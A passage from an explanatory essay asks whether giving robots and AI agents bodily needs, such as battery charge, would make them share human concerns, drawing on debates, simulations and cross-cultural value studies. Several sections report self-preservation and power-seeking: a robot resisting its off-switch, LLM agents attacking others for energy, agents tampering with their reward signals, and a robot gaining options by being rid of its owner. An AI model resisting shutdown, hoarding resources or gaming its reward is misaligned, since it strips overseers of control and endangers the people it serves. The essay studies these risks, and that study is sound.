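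Russell answered that changing the example did not show a mistake in it. He also pointed out that companies already build systems with the wrong objectives. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and Russell took this as evidence that Facebook had chosen the wrong objective. Designers can easily add a penalty for pressing the button once someone has thought of the button, but another participant, Richard Mallah, said there were too many caveats to write each one into an objective.

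The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio tried to summarise the disagreement, suggesting that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of fixing the problem, whereas Russell was not. Alexander Turner, who led the work on the theorem, complained in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* that the participants should have debated how probable it was that seeking power would be optimal, or that machines would learn to do it. Russell's example shows that a machine without a survival instinct can have a reason to resist people, which refutes the claim that only evolved creatures could have such a reason, but it does not show how common such machines would be.

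LeCun's first reply works best for tasks that end, such as fetching a coffee. But a home-care robot always has some reason to stay in operation, because there will be dishes again tomorrow. If the robot also has needs, they give it a further reason to stay in operation, even when there are no dishes to wash.

Giving AI needs makes it harder to reassure people about it. LeCun told the BBC that robots would not be built with human drives such as hunger and self-preservation, but Kadambi and colleagues propose tests in which an agent has to rest or find food even when this conflicts with its assigned task. Another proposal is to make agents mortal and have them try to keep their options open. In the debate, LeCun himself said that instrumental subgoals are "much weaker drives of behavior than hardwired objectives". If that is right, a built-in need for charge could cause more trouble than a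 robot's reason to stay switched on so that it can fetch coffee.

LeCun's evidence for this is the orangutan, which he said does not try to dominate others even though dominance might be useful to it. The example also somewhat helps the case for embodiment, because orangutans have needs, so needs do not automatically bring a desire to rule. But two animals can want the same fruit without either wanting to dominate the other, and the owner and the second robot are in that position with the power bank.

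### When is enough enough?

A thirsty person stops drinking after having enough, as the drive formula predicts. Roland Pihlakas and colleagues argued in 2024 and 2025 that this stopping point makes homeostatic goals safer than goals of maximising something without limit. A robot that needs 10 units of charge gains nothing from an eleventh, but one that is designed to maximise its charge can always use another battery.

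The limit, however, applies to charge inside the robot. Spare batteries on a shelf don't move its internal charge past the set point, and it might need them later. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that a power cut will start tomorrow, and that after each day without power there is a one in two chance of another. A day without charge leaves the robot 4 units short, with a drive of 16, and a spare battery prevents this for one day. The first spare is then worth 0.1 × 16 = 1.6 to the robot, and each further spare is worth half as much as the one before:

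| Spare battery | Chance that the robot will need it | Value to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| Second | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| Third | 0.025 | 0.4 |
| Fourth | 0.0125 | 0.2 |

If getting each battery takes 0.3 in effort, the robot stops after three. With the same effort but a 0.9 chance of another day without power instead of 0.5, the value of each additional battery falls much more slowly, and the robot collects sixteen. If getting batteries takes no effort, it always has some reason to take another. So hoarding can return even though the robot's need is bounded, and how much it hoards depends on what it expects to happen.

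The bound still helps, because however many batteries the robot collects, their total value can't exceed 3.2 in the first case or 16 in the second. An owner could therefore trust the robot not to sacrifice a teacup with a weight of 10 for spare batteries in the first case, but not in the second. If the robot's goal were to store as much charge as possible, the total value would have no limit. The calculation also leaves out vulnerability. If running low made the robot slower at finding power, a shortage would be worse than 16, and the robot would have more reason to stock up early.

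An agent that settles for a "good enough" outcome still tends to keep its options open. Suppose the robot with the four outcomes picks at random from those that meet some threshold. If the rewards come from the same distribution and at least one outcome meets the threshold, the robot is equally likely to choose each outcome, so it still recharges three times in four. The sequel to the power-seeking theorem covers such agents as well as perfect maximisers.

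A bounded goal can also fail if the agent finds a way to register a need as met without meeting it, which researchers call "wireheading". *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) studies wireheading with bounded homeostatic rewards. In one condition, 19 of 20 agents tampered and only 3 solved the task, while in another, none tampered and all 20 solved it. This suggests that the details of the design matter a great deal. A home-care robot that learned to alter its own battery gauge would not compete with people for power, but it might run out of power partway up the stairs.

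### Language-model agents short of energy

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put eight language models in charge of simulated agents on a 30 by 30 grid. An agent used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay still, and gained 50 by reaching an energy source. The researchers told each agent that it would die if its energy ran out, and that it could share energy or "attack and kill" other agents to take theirs. They did not tell it to survive.

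In one experiment, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each, and there were no energy sources. The researchers recorded how often an agent attacked, then repeated the trials with one extra sentence telling the agents they were players in a simulation game. In another experiment, they told an agent to collect treasure within 20 steps and warned it that it had to cross a poison zone that would soon kill it.

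| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Obeyed despite the poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 33% |

Five of the eight models never attacked, and three always obeyed. All the percentages are multiples of one-sixth, which suggests that the researchers ran only about six trials in each condition. They conclude that larger models were more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

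The two experiments don't seem to measure a single survival instinct. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half the trials but always entered the poison. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually refused to enter it, but shared its energy in 83 per cent of the scarcity trials. An agent that cared only about reaching the treasure may also have had good reason to refuse, because it had to stay alive to get there. The agents that always obeyed moved about 7 squares north on average, compared with 13 or 14 when the path was safe, so many of them may have died before they reached the treasure.

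When energy was plentiful, some agents stopped seeking more. Agents running on GPT-4.1 mini stopped moving once they had plenty of energy and the population had reached its limit, while those running on GPT-4o kept exploring. In a separate experiment with GPT-4o mini, most agents reproduced soon after reaching the required 150 units of energy, but a substantial minority built up much larger reserves first.

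None of these agents had the kind of regulatory embodiment that matters for robots. Their energy was a number in the text they received, and nothing happened to the language model when that number reached zero. Masumori and Ikegami attribute the behaviour to training on human writing, which is full of people trying to survive. If they are right, a robot that runs on a language model might already have learned how people behave when they are desperate, and a real need could lead it to behave the same way.

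### Could a real agent work out such strategies?

Heylighen thinks that instrumental convergence depends on an impossible kind of agent. To remove every obstacle to making paperclips, a machine would have to list them all, including hurricanes, rust, termites, software bugs, nesting birds and every human being. It would then have to find the best way to deal with each one and check how the solutions affected each other. Replacing wood with metal, for example, would stop the termites but increase the risk of rust. No computer could handle the frame problem on this scale.

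As with robots, he doubts that language models have needs. If the power fails, the model stops and does nothing to restore it. People maintain the data centre, and the electricity plays no part in the model's decisions. He also argues that intelligent agents have many partly conflicting values, which limit each other. For example, a hungry person eats without restraint, but a less hungry one remembers wanting to lose weight.

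The argument about computation counts against a machine that plans for everything, but an agent can protect itself without doing that. The coffee robot only needs to notice one person and one button. People save money partly because they can't list every emergency they might face, and both money and battery charge help with problems that nobody has foreseen. So an agent that can't calculate the future has a reason to build up reserves, as long as it has learned that reserves tend to help.

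Heylighen's own account of language models explains how they could learn this. He says they choose steps that seem plausible in light of human writing, and that this makes them avoid unethical ones. In Masumori and Ikegami's simulation, however, three of the eight models attacked in at least half of the default trials, and one attacking agent apologised to its target and said it needed energy to survive. The instructions had offered attacking as an option, so the models did not have to invent it, and the other results show that for many models, sharing or doing nothing was more plausible. Researchers have also observed AI systems resisting shutdown and taking unauthorised actions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that real agents can't behave this way.

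His point about conflicting values is stronger, and it matches Thorstad's reason for not robbing the bank. A robot that values its owner's comfort, her belongings and its own charge will often give up some charge for her sake. But which value it acts on can change with its condition, as it does for the hungry person. The owner might watch the robot give up charge for months and still not know what it would do with a nearly flat battery.

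## Would a body like ours lead a machine to share our concerns?

Like a hungry person, a robot with a nearly flat battery will stop working unless it finds what it needs, which may be scarce, and it may need someone else's help to get it. Some researchers think that a machine in this position would come to care about much the same things as people, because human concerns grew out of the same predicament. Their claim is about the machines that people will actually build and live with, so they can accept that a mind could in principle have any goal.

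### Scarcity, cooperation and culture

Cruz (2019), in *Shared Moral Foundations of Embodied Artificial Intelligence*, directs this argument at Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Bostrom treats intelligence as skill at finding the means to any end. Cruz calls this "isolated cognition" and argues that it suits closed, tidy problems such as chess, but that only an embodied agent could cope with open-ended ones. One of Cruz's examples is that when researchers remove most of a leech's body, the nerve cells that control swimming fire too slowly to produce swimming. With normal feedback from the water, the leech swims well.

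Cruz derives the foundations of morality from three conditions of embodied life. Resources are finite, so agents must rank their desires. No individual can flourish fully without coordinating with others. And agents live among tools, buildings, shared knowledge and culture, which they can use only by following other people's conventions. A written note, for example, is useless unless the writer and the reader follow the same rules. A home-care robot would meet all three conditions, and Cruz expects such machines to differ in their values no more than people do.

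During the power cut, the owner and the robot both want the power bank. Cruz lists several ways of settling such a claim, including conflict, deception, dividing the resource and giving up a goal. According to Cruz, they all require each agent to take the other into account. But a robot that hides the power bank from its owner has done that too. Scarcity raises the question of who should get the charge, which any morality has to answer, but it doesn't determine the answer. Similarly, the robot has to choose between the teacup and the tablet because it can catch only one of them, but that limit doesn't determine whether the cup should count for 10 or for 2.

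The need to coordinate narrows the possible answers a little. A robot that lied constantly would soon have nobody willing to work with it, so it would have some reason to keep its word and return favours, but only with the agents it works with. Rats live in people's houses and compete with them for food. They cooperate with one another, but they don't leave food uneaten for people's sake.

Cruz prefers the example of dogs, and ranks them above bonobos and dolphins in open-ended intelligence because they respond to human emotions and treat people as the most important things in their world. But Cruz also mentions the "massive artificial selective pressure" behind these traits, as people chose which dogs would breed for thousands of years. Dogs are good evidence that people can shape an embodied animal to care about them. Rats have similar bodies and live in the same houses but don't care about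 people in this way, which shows that much of dogs' concern for us comes from breeding.

Cruz also defends the argument by saying that an intelligence "too far beyond the pale will not seem like intelligence to us". That may be true, but what we call a machine doesn't change what it does. The resale robot predicts falls accurately and moves its arm well, and its owner's cup would still break if she refused to call the robot intelligent. Cruz excludes special-purpose machines from the argument, and accepts that people will probably build some that serve immoral ends.

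Cruz also accepts that a shared moral outlook may not determine specific behaviour, since people share one and still routinely do wrong. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues trace human concern about suffering to the care that parents give their young. Cruz concedes that machines may lack this foundation, because engineers don't have to make machines that start life helpless. He replies that the three conditions are more basic. They are, but they are so general that many moralities could develop from them, including some under which a machine would not help the owner.

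### From mortality to care

*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* attempts to derive care itself. Its ten authors, who include Leonardo Christov-Moore, Antonio Damasio and Daniel Polani, start from two conditions that they take from Heidegger. An embodied agent is part of its world, so events can damage its sensors, its limbs and even the system that chooses its actions. It also drifts towards states from which it cannot recover unless it acts to avoid them. From here, Christov-Moore and colleagues argue roughly as follows:

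1. An agent that can break down and die has to look after itself if it is to go on acting.
2. It cannot foresee every threat, so the best way to look after itself over a long time is to keep many options open.
3. Other agents can add to its options or take them away, and agents that cooperate can usually achieve more than agents that fight or work alone.
4. It therefore has a reason to protect other agents' ability to act.
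5. It may come to treat agents that it can predict and coordinate with as part of itself, and look after them accordingly.

They measure how open an agent's options are by its "empowerment". As *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) notes, the idea comes from a 2005 paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv. In symbols:

E = max I(A; S′)

Here A is the agent's action, S′ is the state of the world some time later, and I(A; S′) is the number of bits of information that the action carries about that state. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. If each action reliably leads to a different outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes, so a robot that can bring about eight outcomes has 3 bits. A robot with a flat battery has none, because it will stay where it is whatever action its program selects.

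An agent that values its options has a general reason to avoid actions it can't undo. Christov-Moore and colleagues hope this would make a powerful machine wary of drastic gambles. However, as with Turner and colleagues' robot and its vase, this reason applies equally to the tablet and the teacup.

According to the authors, self-care leads to care for others only in "sufficiently interdependent" settings. They acknowledge that agents who see options as a fixed stock to fight over may gain in the short term by restricting others, but they think this usually backfires in an open-ended world. They also acknowledge that an agent motivated to persist might resist shutdown or correction. However, they suggest that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be even more dangerous, and that vulnerable agents may accept correction more readily because they share priorities with people. This last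 suggestion assumes those shared priorities, which are the point in dispute.

Keeping options open helps with very different final goals, so a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would seek empowerment too. Seeking empowerment is therefore no sign that a machine shares human concerns. Making empowerment the goal also removes the safeguard in Thorstad's bank example, because an agent built to maximise its own empowerment pursues power by design.

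Other researchers would have the machine maximise a person's empowerment instead. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) traces this proposal to a 2017 paper by Salge and Polani. The proposal is attractive because the machine needs to know very little about what the person wants, since having more options helps with almost any goal. But if the tablet and the chipped cup fell off the table, a robot that maximised the owner's options would save the tablet, even if she cared more about the cup. She can use the tablet to write to friends, order medicine and watch films, while the cup only lets her drink tea, which she can also do with her other cups.

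The machine would also have to determine whose options to maximise. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) finds, in simulations with a user and a bystander, that an assistant serving the user can reduce what the bystander is able to do. If the owner's sister moved in, a robot that maximised only the owner's options might leave the sister with fewer than she would have without it.

### When one side no longer needs the other

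Suppose the robot can bring about eight outcomes by itself, and eight more in a workshop that only its owner can unlock. She switches the robot off one day in ten, whatever it is doing. Its actions make no difference on those days, so this reduces its empowerment by a tenth. It has 0.9 × log₂ 16 = 3.6 bits of empowerment with her in the house, and would have log₂ 8 = 3 bits without her. Once it learns to open the lock, it would have log₂ 16 = 4 bits without her, which is more than it has with her.

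| | Empowerment with the owner | Empowerment without her |
|---|---|---|
| Only she can open the workshop | 3.6 bits | 3 bits |
| The robot can open it too | 3.6 bits | 4 bits |

At first the robot has a reason to keep her well. Once it can open the door itself, it would have more options without her, even though she hasn't changed.

Christov-Moore and colleagues could fairly reply that this argument covers only the options the robot knows about. In an open-ended world, its owner might one day repair it or warn it about a flood, so a far-sighted robot would want to keep her around. But this gives the robot the least reason to look after the people who can do least for it. The paper names eldercare as one of the jobs such agents might do, and a bedridden owner adds little to a robot's options. It is also unclear whether the robot would come to treat her as part of itself, since that step depends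 on coordination and reliability, and a confused old woman is much harder to predict than a charging dock.

The paper also cites a simulation of an agent and a pet. The agent was built to keep its future as varied as possible, and it gave up some of its freedom of action to let the pet move about more. Nobody had told it to help, but it did so when its representation of the world included the pet's states, because a roaming pet then added to the variety it was seeking. Whether this supports the idea that embodiment can lead to care depends on who decides what the representation includes, and in this simulation the designers decided.

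Cruz agrees that individuals share values because they depend on one another. Cruz writes that an individual that could satisfy all its desires alone would have no need for values that matched anyone else's.

People sometimes stay kind to those they no longer need. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes and another writer disagree about why in the comments on Byrnes's 2024 post *Against empathy-by-default*. Byrnes distinguishes people who are kind because it benefits them from people who find another person's happiness rewarding in itself. He says the first kind will betray you as soon as the situation changes. He doubts that a habit of kindness would survive by itself. As a comparison, he says that driving was illegal and dangerous for him throughout his childhood, but he started "without a second thought" when he was old enough.

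Matthew Barnett replies that in a society with good laws, most people learn that hurting others is against their own interests, and come to see it as wrong and not merely unwise. They keep to the principle for a while even when breaking it would benefit them. Barnett suggests this makes their commitments more credible, because we trust people more with our belongings if they think stealing is wrong. Byrnes objects that it is also usually wise to wear comfortable shoes and use a bookmark, but nobody turns these into moral principles. He thinks people moralise only some useful rules because they have an innate drive to follow the norms of people they admire.

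Barnett's account offers some hope for machines, since people could try to keep them in an environment where helping is rewarded. This would work as long as courts, customers and owners could reward or punish them. Barnett adds that morality changes when the environment does. A machine that outgrew these controls might therefore stop helping.

### Making another agent's hunger count

A designer who doesn't want to rely on dependence can build the other party's need into the machine. Yoshida and Man (2025) tried this with simulated agents in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*. In homeostatic coupling, one agent's drive includes another's, so the first agent treats the other's need as its own.

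The simplest setting imitates an experiment in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food, and the other, the Partner, can only wait. Each agent's energy is either high or low. At every step, high energy has a one in ten chance of becoming low, and it stays low until the agent eats. The Possessor can either eat, which keeps its own energy high, or pass the food to the Partner. The trial ends if either agent has low energy for ten steps in a row.

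Yoshida and Man compared four conditions. In the first, the Possessor responded only to its own energy. In the second, which they call cognitive empathy, it could also perceive the Partner's energy. In the third, affective empathy, it could not perceive the Partner's energy, but its own drive included half of the Partner's:

D = D(Possessor) + 0.5 × D(Partner)

The fourth condition combined perception and coupling. The researchers trained the agents 20 times in each condition with reinforcement learning, rewarding them for reducing D.

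How generous the agent is depends on the coupling weight, which the researchers chose. We can calculate its effect from the agent's drive, which is 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.00 when it is low, a difference of about 2.94. Suppose the Possessor has high energy, the Partner has low energy, and the weight is 0.5. Passing the food lowers the Possessor's coupled drive by half of 2.94, or 1.47. It also leaves the Possessor with a one in ten chance of running low, which adds an expected 0.29 to its drive. Looking one step ahead, the Possessor should share. With a weight below 0.1 it should eat instead, and if both agents are low, it should feed itself first unless the weight is above 1.

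As expected, the trained Possessor rarely shared food without coupling, whether or not it could perceive the Partner's energy. With coupling, it kept both agents going for long periods. Coupled agents that couldn't perceive the Partner's energy passed food very often, just in case, while those that could perceive it passed food mainly when that energy was low.

In the second setting, the Possessor moves along a line of five squares with food at one end and the trapped Partner at the other, so it has to carry the food across. Energy is now continuous, with a set point of 0. It falls by 0.003 at each step, a meal adds 0.1, and the trial ends if either agent's energy goes below −1 or above 1. The drive is the square of energy's distance from the set point.

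Yoshida and Man also tested whether an agent could learn to read another's need. They gave both agents the same fixed function for turning internal energy into an outward "emotional expression", a list of five numbers. The Possessor could observe its own energy and expression, so it could learn a "decoder" that inferred energy from expression. It then applied the decoder to the Partner's expression. The table gives the average number of steps for which both agents survived, with 95 per cent confidence intervals, for a trained decoder and for one left at random settings.

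| What the Possessor had | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Sight of the Partner's expression | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| The Partner's decoded energy | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Coupling only | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Coupling and sight of the expression | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |
| Coupling and the decoded energy | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

An agent that starts at its set point and never eats reaches −1 after about 333 steps (1 ÷ 0.003). The uncoupled Possessors' totals of around 350 are therefore roughly what we would expect if they never fed the Partner. The benefit of coupling is very large, but the extra benefit of also perceiving the need, from 2,147 steps to 2,812, is less certain because the confidence intervals overlap.

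The decoder works because the two agents express hunger in exactly the same way. This somewhat supports the idea that similar bodies help agents read each other's needs, though Yoshida and Man did not test agents with different expressions. A robot that shows a low battery with a red light could not learn from its own case what an owner's tears mean, though it might learn by watching people. But the decoder alone did not make the Possessor help. The motive came from the coupling, and even coupled agents with an untrained decoder kept the Partner alive far longer than uncoupled agents with a trained one. Yoshida and Man did not expect this result and could not fully explain it.

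In the third setting, both agents move freely over a two-dimensional field and can feed each other. An agent whose energy falls below −0.7 can't move until its partner feeds it. While both can move, each has a 0.0005 chance per step of an accident that drops its energy to −0.7, leaving its partner about 300 steps to save it. Coupled agents learned to fetch food for an immobilised partner, but uncoupled agents did not.

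### What did the partner's death cost?

The two-dimensional field seems to test the argument that mortality leads to care. Both agents are vulnerable, each may need the other to rescue it, and the trial ends for both if either dies. Yet without coupling, neither agent learned to help the other.

The reward makes it a weaker test than it looks. An agent earns 100 times any fall in its drive and loses 100 times any rise, and Yoshida and Man describe no separate penalty for the end of a trial. An agent can therefore gain at most 100 times its present drive over the rest of a trial. A hungry agent with energy of −0.5 has a drive of 0.25, so it could lose up to 25 in future reward if the trial ends, while a well-fed agent at its set point has a drive of 0 and would lose nothing. If the well-fed agent goes on living, it can only become hungry and then, at best, relieve that hunger. So the agent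 in the best condition to prevent its partner's death loses no future reward if the partner dies.

The coupled agent is penalized as its partner starves. As the partner's energy falls from 0 to −1, the partner's drive rises from 0 to 1. Half of that rise, multiplied by 100, gives the coupled agent a penalty of 50. The partner's death adds no further penalty.

The agents also discounted future rewards too heavily to learn to help each other for the sake of later help. Training discounted rewards by one per cent per step, so a rescue 500 steps in the future counted for less than one per cent as much as an immediate one. Each agent had an accident only about once in 2,000 steps, so an agent that saved its partner would get almost no credit for the help it might receive in return. In the food-sharing and grid settings, the Partner could never help the Possessor.

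The study is therefore good evidence that perceiving a need does not motivate an agent that has no stake in it. It is much weaker evidence on whether agents that depend on each other over a long time would come to care, because these agents barely had such a relationship. Christov-Moore and colleagues call the finding the most directly relevant to their account of care. But they want care to follow from the conditions of embodiment, and although all the agents in the experiments had those conditions in a simple form, only those with an added reward term helped. Yoshida and Man suggest in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, their earlier version of the study, that helping requires some motivation beyond each individual's homeostasis.

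### Does empathy come free with a learning brain?

An agent might also acquire something like coupling by mistake. In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023), Beren Millidge argues that mammals do. A brain's world model describes situations in detail, but its basic rewards, such as food and pain, are few and simple. To plan, the brain needs a "reward model" that predicts how good or bad a situation will be, including those it has never experienced. A world model with separate concepts for "I am in pain" and "she is in pain" would need about twice the space and data, so an efficient one represents them in similar ways. The reward model may then treat her pain as bad too, although it learned only from the animal's own pain.

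If Millidge is right, creatures should empathise more with those more similar to them, and he cites evidence that people empathise more with species that are closer relatives. He also cites experiments in which rats would not pull a lever for food if doing so gave another rat a painful shock. The link between similarity and empathy is perhaps the best argument for giving machines bodies like ours, since a machine with a similar body might represent our states much as it represents its own. Millidge notes that an AI system spread across a data centre would be embodied very differently, though training on human writing might bring its representations closer to ours.

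A robot that has to keep its motors cool might represent its owner's burnt hand somewhat like its own overheated wrist. It is harder to see what in its body would resemble missing a husband. The similarity between a burn and overheating could give the robot a reason to keep her away from the stove without giving it a reason to catch a falling cup that reminds her of him.

In *Against empathy-by-default*, a reply to Millidge, Byrnes argues that learning should separate "I am eating" from "Ahmed is eating", because only one of them fills my stomach. In the same way, tofu and feta look alike, but someone who likes tofu doesn't go on liking feta for that reason after tasting it. Suppose a robot gives its own overheating a value of −10 and at first gives its owner's burns −6 by association. Each time she burns herself while its motors stay cool, the reward model's prediction is wrong. If the model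 corrects a tenth of the error each time, her burns will count for only about −0.6 after 22 of them. Byrnes accepts that this spillover might briefly affect a small child, but does not think it could explain why adults make great sacrifices for others.

When commenters raised similar objections to *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, Millidge agreed that strong optimisation would probably remove the effect and said that he was not proposing a full solution to alignment. He suggested that designers could use the spillover as a starting point and train the machine to extend it. He also thinks that the brain may add real rewards to the signal, depending on whether the other person is a friend or an enemy. With that addition, the two positions are quite close, because something besides ordinary learning would then sustain the empathy.

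There is a little experimental evidence about shared representations. Wyrick (2025), in *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, trained small neural networks on a cooperative game called "Frog and Toad". Some developed units that responded both to the network's own distress and to its partner's, provided that the network was a suitable size and the game linked the two players' fortunes. Wyrick argues that an overly large network can memorise each situation separately, whereas Millidge suggested that larger models might have more empathy. Because Wyrick's networks learned from examples of correct answers (supervised learning), the results don't show that shared representations would lead an agent to help if nobody had marked helping as correct.

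Byrnes's own explanation, in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), is a dedicated circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem, old parts of the brain that regulate the body. Innate detectors respond to faces, voices and other signs of a person. They briefly draw attention away from one's own bodily feelings, so any feeling that comes to mind then is probably the other person's. The circuit turns that feeling into a reward of one's own, so that if the person counts as a friend, their pleasure feels good and their pain feels bad, especially if the encounter seems important. Byrnes describes the details as speculative and oversimplified.

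Even a working circuit of this kind could go wrong in a robot. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes points out that if another person's suffering is unpleasant to think about, people can feel better by not thinking about it. They look away, or persuade themselves that the sufferer is fine or doesn't matter. He thinks the wish to be seen as compassionate is part of what stops them from always doing this. A robot that found suffering unpleasant but had no such wish might respond to a broken teacup by staying out of its owner's room until she had stopped crying.

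If Byrnes is right, a body like ours would lead a machine to share our concerns only if it included this circuit. Engineers could copy human hands, hunger and frailty and still leave out the part that makes someone else's pain matter. They would also have to get the circuit's friend-or-enemy setting right, because in Byrnes's model the same circuit produces compassion for friends and spite towards enemies. A robot that came to count its owner as an enemy could know exactly what the teacup meant to her and have a reason to let it fall.

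## Do people, who share one kind of body, care about the same things?

Researchers can't yet check whether a machine with a body much like a human one would share human concerns, because nobody has built one, but they can check whether people share those concerns. People have much the same organs and needs, and nearly all of them grow up among other people. If having that kind of body were sufficient for shared concern, people would care about things to similar degrees and would mind when others got hurt. If it were necessary, people who lacked some ordinary part of bodily life, such as the ability to feel pain, would not care about what that part makes important to everyone else. Having the same kind of body might also only make shared concern more common.

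Studies of people are a better test of whether a human body is sufficient than of whether it is necessary. A single callous person is enough to show that it isn't sufficient, but everyone in these studies has a human body, including the people who can't feel pain.

### Three philosophers on what people have in common

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein used the phrase "form of life" for the shared activities and reactions that a language depends on. People can agree on a table's length only because they use rulers in the same way and accept the same results. Words for sensations depend on the body more directly. When a child falls and cries, adults teach the child to say "it hurts" instead. Wittgenstein also remarked that if a lion could talk, we would not understand it.

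A robot that never cried or winced would have to learn the word "pain" some other way, and might use it differently from us in unfamiliar cases. This prediction is about understanding, so at most it supports the informational version of the objection. People who share a form of life can still disagree about how much things matter. If the owner's sister thinks the teacup should have gone to a charity shop years ago, the two women can argue only because they agree on what cups and gifts are. Scholars dispute whether Wittgenstein meant one form of life for the whole species or a different one for each culture. If each culture has its own, a machine that took part in human customs for long enough might share our form of life without our kind of body.

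Martha Nussbaum gave the body a larger role in her 1988 paper "Non-Relative Virtues". Following Aristotle, she starts from spheres of experience in which nearly every human being has to make choices. Everyone is mortal, can be hurt and gets hungry, and resources are usually scarce. The name of a virtue refers to whatever it is to choose well in one of these spheres. "Courage" refers to choosing well when in serious danger, "moderation" to choosing well about bodily pleasures, and "justice" to choosing well about scarce resources. Two cultures with different ideas of courage are therefore disagreeing about the same thing, just as people with different theories of thunder are disagreeing about the same noise.

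Nussbaum accepts that culture affects how people experience even hunger and the fear of death, and that a sphere may allow more than one good answer. Under her approach, a machine would share some of our questions. The home-care robot can break, and it competes for electricity, so it would face something like the questions of courage and justice. But it has no appetite for food or drink to moderate, and it would not have to work out how to grieve unless it could lose someone. Aristotle similarly thought the gods would look absurd making contracts and returning deposits. Even where the robot did share a question with us, neither Nussbaum's argument nor Cruz's argument from scarcity implies that it would arrive at our answer.

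Philippa Foot thought that nobody could accept the facts about a rude remark and deny that it was rude. She later developed a theory of goodness based on how living things live. In *Natural Goodness* (2001), she judges a plant or animal by what its kind needs. Wolves hunt in packs, so a wolf that shares the kill without joining the hunt is defective, even if it eats well. People need to be able to rely on one another's promises, much as wolves need to hunt together. Foot gives the example of an explorer who had promised a servant never to photograph him, and who kept his word even when the man was asleep and would never have known.

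Foot applies this standard only to living things. Other things are good or bad according to what people want from them, so a robot that dropped the cup would be a bad home-care robot because its owner needs a better one. If a future robot did count as a living thing, its own way of life would determine what was good for its kind, and that might have nothing to do with keepsakes. Foot's theory also doesn't predict that every person will care about others, since even the wolf that skips the hunt has an ordinary wolf's body.

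### Do people in different countries rank values alike?

In *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, Schwartz and Bardi (2001) looked for agreement between cultures, although most psychologists had looked for differences. Participants rated more than 50 values as guiding principles in their lives, on a scale from −1 ("opposed to my principles") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). Schwartz and Bardi grouped most of these values into ten types and averaged the ratings of each type in each country. The participants included about 14,000 schoolteachers from 56 countries, about 19,000 students from 54, and samples, some only roughly representative, of the general population in 13.

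| Type of value | Examples | Rank, general samples | Rank, teachers | Rank, students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | Honesty, helpfulness | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Self-direction | Freedom, creativity | 2= | 2 | 2 |
| Universalism | Equality, social justice | 2= | 3 | 3 |
| Security | Family security | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Conformity | Obedience, self-discipline | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Achievement | Success, ambition | 6 | 6 | 4 |
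| Hedonism | Pleasure | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Stimulation | Daring, a varied life | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Tradition | Respect for tradition | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Power | Wealth, social power | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Most countries came close to this pattern. Schwartz and Bardi correlated each country's ratings with the average of the others, where 1 means that the two rise and fall exactly together. The mean correlation was 0.92 for the general samples, 0.90 for the teachers and 0.91 for the students. The main exception was Africa, where the mean was 0.80 for teachers and 0.73 for students. In every black African sample of teachers or students, the average person rated conformity highest and gave unusually little importance to self-direction. Students in Fiji and the Philippines did the same. The answers in some of these samples were unreliable, which Schwartz and Bardi think explains part of the difference but not all.

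Schwartz and Bardi's study can't show how much of the agreement comes from bodies, since all the participants also lived in groups. Schwartz and Bardi trace values to three universal requirements: meeting biological needs, coordinating with other people, and keeping groups going. They explain why benevolence comes first mostly by what groups need, arguing that a family or other close group would be full of conflict if its members did not value helping one another. Pleasure, which has perhaps the most obvious link to the body, comes seventh, and they give it as an example of a value whose importance people don't agree on. The study therefore suggests that a shared kind of body at most helps people share priorities.

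More recent studies also find both agreement and difference. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (2025) reports that Chinese participants ranked the security of society first, unlike people in other cultures, but ranked stimulation and power last, as people elsewhere do. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) examined 150 combinations of a behaviour and a situation. Norms differed between societies, but people in more and less individualistic societies broadly agreed on which combinations were more inconsiderate, vulgar or senseless than others.

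Priorities can also change while bodies stay the same. According to *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024), countries' values moved further apart between 1981 and 2022, especially on tolerance and self-expression. Human anatomy didn't change noticeably in that time, so something else must have changed people's priorities.

### How can people share a ranking and still disagree?

A country's average can hide a great deal of disagreement between its people. Suppose that two villages have two inhabitants each, who rate three values from 0 to 7:

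| | Helping friends | Independence | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada, hill village | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Ben, hill village | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| **Hill average** | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Cleo, valley village | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Dan, valley village | 4 | 7 | 0 |
| **Valley average** | 5 | 4 | 2 |

The two averages are identical, so their correlation is 1. In both, helping friends comes first, independence second and wealth third, but none of the four people ranks the values in that order.

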